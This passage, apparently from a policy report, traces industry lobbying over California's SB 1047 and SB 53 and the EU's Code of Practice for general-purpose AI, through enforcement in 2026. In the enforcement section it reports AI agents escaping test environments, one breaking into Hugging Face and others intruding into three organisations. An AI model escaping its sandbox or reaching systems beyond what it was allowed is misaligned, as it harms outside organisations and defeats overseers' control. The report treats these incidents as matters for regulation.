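| Deleting a model | Court may order it after harm or imminent risk | Replace with secure storage of a few copies | No longer named as a remedy |
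| Uniform price lists | Required | Delete | Deleted |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Delete | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

The legislature also moved the deadline for recording specific tests from before training to before release. It exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data). Anthropic had asked for a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

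The amendments followed Anthropic's letter by about three weeks and match it on several points, but other people wanted some of the same changes. Wiener had told an audience at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, that he would be open to dropping the Division. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and attributes the removal of price lists to feedback from both start-ups and larger companies. Under the amended bill, courts judging reasonable care were to consider, among other things, the quality of the SSP, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with comparable models. An earlier draft had already listed much the same points for jury instructions.

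The biggest change was to enforcement. Under the text as passed, the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction over any breach, but could seek a civil penalty only if the breach caused harm or created an imminent risk. These powers were somewhat stronger than *Silicon Republic* described. It reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though the office could ask a company to stop an operation it found dangerous. A company that did nothing worse than fail to publish an SSP would face an injunction but no civil penalty. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act before harm in such a case, but had not specified the sanction.

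The audit requirements became stricter. Audits would begin two years earlier, and an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, would write binding rules for them by January 2027. An auditor could not block a release, but the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, which had to list any breaches the auditor found.

### The case for "very adaptable regulation"

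On 21 August Anthropic (2024) sent another letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Gavin Newsom. The company judged the new bill to be halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original, and thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Journalists described Anthropic's position differently. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) listed the company among the opponents, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed it among the cautious supporters. Axios was more accurate, though Anthropic never asked the governor to sign.

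Anthropic saw a clear benefit in requiring every large developer to adopt an SSP, since some still had none and others were vague about theirs. It also noted that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its SSP or test results. Its remaining concerns were mostly about discretion. Auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, under rules written by the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic feared that poor implementation could bring back the prescriptive enforcement it thought the amendments had removed. It called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", but thought the burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

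The second half of the letter discusses regulation more generally. Amodei argued that the speed of AI progress makes rules urgent, but also means that methods of reducing risk are changing quickly and often look more like open research problems than established practice. He called for a framework "very adaptable to rapid change in the field" and named three ways to build one: third-party auditors, rules that shape incentives without prescribing behaviour, and requirements to have a safety process without prescribing what is in it.

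Banks had claimed that their methods were already better than the regulators' rule, while Anthropic said that nobody's methods were good enough to put into a rule. Both concluded that firms' own judgement should play a larger part. Like the banks, Anthropic believed companies were better placed than most others to work out which practices prevent harm.

Anthropic thought disclosure alone was not enough, because under a law that required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, and suggested greater liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a reason to prevent them, or regulation through insurance. Insurance would partly address the problem of a developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes, because an insurer would have to price the risk beforehand.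 Anthropic did not explain in the letter how any of these would work.

In Anthropic's 2024 version of an "adaptive" law, developers would be free to choose the content of their SSPs but would face a penalty for choosing badly, although only after a catastrophe. A law that adopted the freedom and the disclosure but dropped the liability would be the one Amodei warned about.

Amodei also thought prescriptive rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", as they do for aircraft and cars. That meant August 2026 to August 2027, and by 2026 developers were asking for audits and monitoring. In the same letter he estimated that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. If both estimates were right, the first models capable of serious harm could well arrive while the state was still relying on companies' own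 judgement, as Anthropic wanted. That approach might still have been the best choice, since a bad fixed rule could do more harm than a flexible one, but the risk makes the strength of the liability provisions more important.

### OpenAI asks for federal rules only

On the same day, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, without proposing changes to it (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, including the focus on safe development and deployment, but said that only the federal government should regulate frontier models.

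Kwon's main argument, on national security, was that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks belong with federal agencies that have the expertise and can deal with a crisis, and that states competing for the same few experts would spread them more thinly. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He cited Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August, published by the committee's Democrats, she saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state.

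The national security argument has some force. California has no intelligence service, and much of what governments know about biological weapons is secret. But the amended bill partly addressed this. It required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and the state's rules for auditors had to be consistent with that guidance. The text as passed also included a clause, absent from the July draft, under which the law would not apply where federal law preempted it, so an act of Congress could have displaced it.

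OpenAI proposed little to replace the bill. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that the company supported. He said one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third funded or promoted AI education. None of the three would require a developer to test a model or follow a safety plan. Kwon also pointed to voluntary commitments and to an executive order by President Biden that a later president could withdraw.

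Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic. This is nearly right, as Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board but not to any duty the bill placed on developers. Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged that the core provisions were reasonable and implementable, which goes beyond what Kwon wrote. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

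He had a stronger reply to the threat that companies would leave. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill applied to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters, so moving away would not have freed a developer from its duties unless it also gave up its customers in the state. A company could still have held back a model from California, as Lofgren had also warned.

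### Other companies, trade associations and employees

Meta had objected earlier, in June, when its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his claim that there were no benchmarks for the kinds of safety testing the bill called for. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numerical values that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and change them, and it therefore worried about harm from versions it no longer controlled.

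Meta, like Anthropic, thought the science of testing was immature, but it reached a different conclusion. Anthropic wanted companies to write down their current methods and answer for them later. Meta argued that industry and governments were still working out which tests to use. A month earlier, Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, promising to assess its models for severe risk. This was not strictly a contradiction, because a company can promise to use its best judgement and still object to a court reviewing it. But the promise only made sense if some useful assessment was already possible.

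The open-source complaint had more substance. Under the July bill, a developer's SSP had to cover versions that other people made by modifying its model, and a company that publishes its weights cannot monitor or recall those versions. Under an August change described in Calvin's overview, the original developer would be responsible only if its model materially enabled the harm, so it would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The threshold for fine-tuning also protected smaller developers. Publishing weights still made it harder to show reasonable care, but arguably it should for a model whose misuse could be catastrophic.

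Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop and deploy AI. Microsoft also sent them a long letter. According to The Markup, which described the letters before the August amendments, Google, Microsoft and Meta had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

Trade associations took a harder line than Anthropic, even after the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, and called for a national approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and duplicative of federal work. On 6 September a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees"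 and liability "regardless of culpability". Neither phrase fits the final text, because reasonable care is a test of fault and even the July draft had stated that assurance did not mean certainty.

Members of Congress gave more weight than the trade associations did to the argument that AI safety science was immature. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, published by House Science Committee Democrats, they called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to implement the bill were significantly underdeveloped. This was a respectable reason to delay an outcome standard, but a weaker one for opposing the duty to publish an SSP, which several companies already met.

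The bill had supporters inside the industry too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, cautiously backed it, according to Axios. Fortune (2024) noted that Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who ran the Center for AI Safety, also supported it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk's position is not evidence that xAI itself lobbied for the bill.

Employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting SB 1047, although all three companies opposed it (Improve the News, *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI*). One former employee's account helps explain why people in the laboratories might have wanted the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules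 required. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," he said.

Kokotajlo's story is one person's allegation, but it bears on every framework-based law, because employees can see whether a company follows its own plan and outsiders seldom can. Anthropic had asked the legislature to protect whistleblowers only if they reported false statements about an SSP or a failure to follow it. That would cover a case like Kokotajlo's, but not an engineer who believed a model was dangerous even though the company had followed its SSP. The bill as passed protected both. Anthropic worried that such broad wording would lead to spurious reports and leaks of trade secrets. But if each company decides what its SSP contains, then without the broader protection a regulator would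 miss cases where a company faithfully follows a weak SSP.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that "Adaptability is critical" and that any effective framework must keep pace with the technology. He used the developers' vocabulary, but his objections differed from theirs.

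He first objected that the bill chose which models to cover by their cost and computing power. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill's text partly supports him. The Government Operations Agency could change the computing threshold every year from 2027, but it could not remove the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. Anthropic's request would have made this worse, because it wanted the agency to be able only to raise the threshold.

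His other objection was that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Considering these factors is sensible for many harms, because an error in a tool that screens job applicants or helps to treat patients matters more than an error in one that suggests recipes.

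The test is a poor fit for the harms in SB 1047. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary consumer chatbot, and someone who steals its weights can misuse it before the developer deploys it. The duties also fell mainly on the company that trained the model. A business that used a large model to summarise its e-mails would have had no safety duties under the bill unless it had trained the model or spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it.

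Newsom rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and called for "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences for bad actors. That position is hard to reconcile with a model in which the main penalty comes after the disaster. He asked instead for a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

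The opponents therefore got the veto they wanted, although the governor did not publicly adopt their main reasons. He chose which reasons to include in his veto message, so it cannot show how much the letters, the members of Congress or the fear of losing companies influenced him. He did write that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and in May he had warned publicly against overregulation.

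Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, to help design guardrails for future legislation. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and had founded an AI company, World Labs, that had raised $230 million. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the veto was a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. He introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

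## 2024 to 2026: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act, which had entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and heavier ones on suppliers of the most capable models, but gives little detail on how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts write the details in a Code of Practice, and from September 2024 developers focused their lobbying on the Code.

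### Duties in the Act, details in the Code

All suppliers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under Article 55, suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Prović reports that the Code's drafters expected these duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies at a time, although the threshold would have covered about 33 models in mid-2025. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one company can have several such models and the Commission can change the threshold.

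To keep the Act from going out of date, the EU's legislators wrote it in broad terms, requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without specifying them. That risked leaving companies unsure how to comply. European standards bodies would normally supply the technical detail, but they can take years and the duties were to apply from 2 August 2025, so the Code was meant to fill the gap. Officials can also revise a code without reopening the law, although Prović noted in July 2025 that the Commission still needed a regular procedure for doing so.

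Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties either way. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign must comply by other means and show that they are equally effective. Prović expects such companies to face closer scrutiny. The Commission may also give the Code general validity throughout the EU, which would make it the official measure of compliance even for companies that refused to sign. OpenAI later asked California to accept the Code as compliance with state law.

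### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office, a new unit of the Commission, ran the drafting. It appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. Over 1,000 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments contributed through workshops and written comments on each draft.

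Developers also met the chairs separately, in workshops for companies whose models the Code would cover. These meetings had a practical purpose, since only the developers know how their tests and safeguards work, but they also let developers argue their case with no one there to contradict them. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Commission had also let campaign groups take part, which the Act did not require.

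### How the text changed

The list of risks that every signatory must assess became shorter. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated mandatory "systemic risks" from additional risks that companies could consider, and kept large-scale illegal discrimination in the mandatory group. Google and Microsoft asked governments to make assessing it optional, and the third draft did so.

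The final Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Commission lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that suppliers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Discrimination can therefore still count as a systemic risk, but the company has to identify it first.

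The narrower list is defensible, because discrimination usually arises when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. But the EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027, so for now the change leaves a larger gap than it appeared to in 2025.

The final Code kept the requirement for outside testing, with exceptions. Independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk unless the company can show that the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company decide whether to use outside testers, whereas under the Code a company that does not use them must justify this to the AI Office. The company still makes the initial judgement about whether two models are similar, so the rule depends on a regulator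 able to challenge that judgement.

The Code requires each company to write a safety framework, which it calls a Safety and Security Framework. The company must define levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and justify them. It must describe the safeguards for each level, estimate when its models may reach the next level, and explain how it will keep the document up to date. It must also assess each model at set points during development and then decide whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop. The company still chooses its own thresholds, and the Code doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. American rules for meat processors similarly let companies set many of their own limits and choose their safeguards.

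The requirements on internal organisation are unusually detailed. The framework must show who is responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is done properly. Companies must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a checklist for dividing up the work, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. The requirements can therefore become more detailed after companies have signed. Here a public authority is adding the detail, whereas developers who asked California for adaptive rules mostly meant that companies should do the adapting.

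The final Code weakened protection for whistleblowers by replacing the provisions in earlier drafts with a reference to the existing EU directive. Prović thinks this probably would not protect employees outside the EU, where most frontier developers have their staff. If so, an American employee in Kokotajlo's position would get no whistleblower protection from the Code.

Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also leave out sensitive commercial information. Anthropic had asked California for nearly the opposite in 2024, with a published safety and security protocol and little role for the state before a catastrophe. EU officials can read material that a company would not publish, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well the officials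 review it.

Copyright, which lies outside these four points, produced the hardest lobbying. The table shows changes whose earlier and later forms are on record.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Later text | Companies' request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory to assess (second draft) | Optional category (third draft) | Google and Microsoft asked for this |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information (third draft) | Google and Microsoft objected to having to prove compliance |
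| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk (third draft) | Companies objected to the copyright measures generally |
| Whistleblowers | Specific provisions | Reference to the existing directive (final text) | None on record |

### The study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl

Most of the evidence on these requests comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl published in April 2025. The two groups interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and read confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had given to member states, as well as one by Meta. They concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages and won a much weaker Code.

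Their first finding was that fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of organisations invited to the developers' workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources told the two groups that the AI Office did not send those organisations the minutes despite a commitment to do so.

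In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Some had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Campaign groups got their own workshop, but only after the third draft, when officials told them it was too late for more than minor changes. These details matter more than the number of participants, because a few people who can explain to the drafters why a sentence will not work may have more influence than a thousand who can vote on questions.

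The two groups also found that the consultants helping the AI Office had commercial ties to developers. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera, the second, had been bought by Accenture, which works with several of the companies. The third was the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose paying corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consultants organised meetings and, according to sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups then prepared a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman.

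The study's strongest evidence is in the lobbying papers. Google and Microsoft asked for the change on discrimination in identical words, and the next draft contained it. This shows that the companies coordinated, but not that their request caused the change, because the chairs may have had their own reasons for concentrating on dangers from a model's most advanced capabilities. The study also focuses on requests that succeeded. Goldbach's count for Basel II included the positions that banks lost, and a similar count for the Code might look less one-sided, since outside evaluation stayed in the text despite industry resistance.

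The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and reports his claim that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the workshops held only for developers. The article includes no reply from the companies, but Google had already complained to the Commission at a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but that is weak evidence of who had the chairs' attention.

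In June, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious allegation that the Commission had met privately with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society, a think tank. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no details of the meetings. If they were right, the other participants had no chance to answer the companies' final objections, much as American community bankers found the modelling approach settled by the time they reached the Basel Committee.

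### The American letter and the bargaining power of a signature

The US government sided with the companies. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Bloomberg, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and urged the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. President Trump had already threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies, and Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that European regulation could kill AI.

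Washington did not get the pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned. The later package that postponed the high-risk rules left the Commission's powers over these models untouched, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The letter may still have affected the tone of the last negotiations, when the Commission was under pressure to show that its rules were business-friendly. The Commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had promised in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

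The companies' own leverage came from the Code being voluntary. A representative of a campaign group told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so the drafters would give the companies enough to make them sign. Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argue that some officials had come to treat signatures as the measure of success, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Regulators had been in a similar position over Basel II, when they wanted many banks to qualify for internal ratings. But unlike in a purely voluntary scheme, the EU could adopt the Code, or stricter rules, without the companies' agreement.

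### Who signed, and why

Meta threatened most openly not to sign. In a confidential paper on the second draft, it called the text "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in early 2025 Meta's top lobbyist made signing conditional on significant changes, while Nemitz and Oueslati write that the company announced in February that it would not sign. The text changed substantially, but Meta still refused. On 18 July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, so it must show that it complies by means other than the Code's procedures.

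Earlier in 2025, Google had cast doubt on its participation and, like Microsoft, had argued in a lobbying paper that the Code went beyond the Act. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, nevertheless announced on 30 July that the company would sign, while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Microsoft also signed. Its president, Brad Smith, had said earlier that month that the company would probably do so once it had read the documents.

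The day after the Code was published, OpenAI said it intended to sign, but argued that Europe had focused too much on regulation. A year later, days before enforcement began, it set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Anthropic said on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign. It noted that the required frameworks built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy and argued that safety rules must stay flexible as the science develops.

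xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the Code harmed innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice fits a non-profit representative's remark to Corporate Europe Observatory that companies' resistance to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Several of the large developers already had safety frameworks, which the safety chapter mostly formalised and tightened, whereas the copyright chapter affected the supply of training data.

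By July 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta had still not signed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike California's Attorney General under the final SB 1047, the Commission can impose a penalty before there is harm or imminent risk.

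The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model suppliers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

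More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. She did not name the recipients. The Commission left out some suppliers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cooperation can therefore spare a company a formal request, which gives companies another reason to sign the code. It is also a reason to ask how thorough the informal dialogue is.

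The Commission publicly raised its new powers after incidents involving the models of two frontier developers. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models made unauthorised intrusions into three organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

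In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Signing the Code has not protected either company from questions. They replied on 24 November.

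In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not yet fined a developer over safety.

Few people are available to assess those replies. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Code lets each company choose its thresholds and argue that a model is similar to a safe one, so the AI Office has to examine those choices one company at a time. Checking compliance with a fixed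 rule would take less expertise, if a good one could be written.

The Code also did not settle whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models escaped during testing. But Article 55 also covers risks that arise while a company develops a model with systemic risk, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts accept it, developers will have to answer for how they handle dangerous models before release. If the exemption prevails, the Act will not cover the kind of accident that prompted the EU's first safety inquiries into named developers.

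## 2025: California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047. The law makes the largest frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no standard for how safe their models must be. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies in its position as already compliant. Several trade associations were still asking for changes days before the final vote.

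### The working group's report

The expert group that Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047 became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report on 17 June. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the report recommended an approach of "trust, but verify" without endorsing a particular bill.

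The first half of that phrase meant relying on developers for information, since they know most about their own models, and requiring them to publish it. The group cited the tobacco industry as a warning because it hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The second half meant outside checks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, quotes the group's view that "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". The group thought outside assessors would be more numerous and more varied in background than a company's own testers, and would have no commercial tie to the company.

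The group also recommended that developers report serious incidents and that users be able to report them too. It wanted broader whistleblower protections than the law usually provides, because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. To decide which companies to cover, it advised using computing power as a first filter at most and cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Supporters and critics of SB 53 both later quoted the report in their favour.

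Anthropic welcomed the draft in March. It pointed out that no law required frontier developers to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish their policies or tests, and that some companies therefore did not. It wanted the state to close this gap in a "light-touch" way, and soon, because it expected powerful AI perhaps as early as the end of 2026.

In 2024, Anthropic called for liability for a weak policy because it thought transparency alone was not enough. Its short response to the draft report did not mention liability, and neither did its endorsement of SB 53 in September.

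### The bill in July

When the state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener added the requirements for safety frameworks on 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported.

The July text applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It required the developer to publish and implement a safety and security protocol, a term carried over from SB 1047, describing its tests and safeguards "in specific detail". With each new model, the developer had to publish the results of its risk assessments. It also had to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use by its own staff, often before release. The committee thought this duty particularly important because the most serious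 risks may emerge well before a model reaches customers. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

At the hearing on 16 July Wiener agreed to several amendments, most of which made the bill stricter.

- From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell.
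- The protocol would have to state the developer's capability thresholds. The first time a model reached one, the developer would have to tell the Attorney General.
- Penalties would run from $10,000, for an unknowing breach that endangered nobody, to $10 million for a repeated and knowing breach that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.
- Only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue would fall under the bill, a figure that Anthropic had used in its own proposal for transparency rules nine days earlier.

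The committee defended audits by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that few qualified AI auditors existed and set the date at 2030 to give the market four years to grow. Auditors would only have checked whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework was any good.

The committee also reconsidered the deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 allowed 15 days, as Anthropic had requested in 2024 when SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. New York's bill on frontier models also allowed 72 hours. The committee kept the 15 days but also required developers to notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

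Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. Its supporters included Common Sense Media, the service workers' union SEIU California and the research organisation Redwood Research. The Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the duties were minimal compared with what developers already did voluntarily.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The Chamber of Progress objected to planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario", although the bill covered only risks of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was not in the bill's July text. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association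 opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

These four groups made a more careful case. They argued that detailed disclosure would help attackers, much as a bank would help robbers by publishing the location of its cameras. They also appealed to adaptability, writing that a developer should not have to keep using a safeguard named in its published protocol if a better one became available. This is a fair point about any binding plan, though the bill already let a developer change its protocol at any time if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

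The same associations were much less keen on adaptability when it meant letting the state update the law. The July text let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. The associations objected that this would give an office without subject expertise power over the law's scope, and suggested that a legislative committee might do this better.

### What the legislature cut

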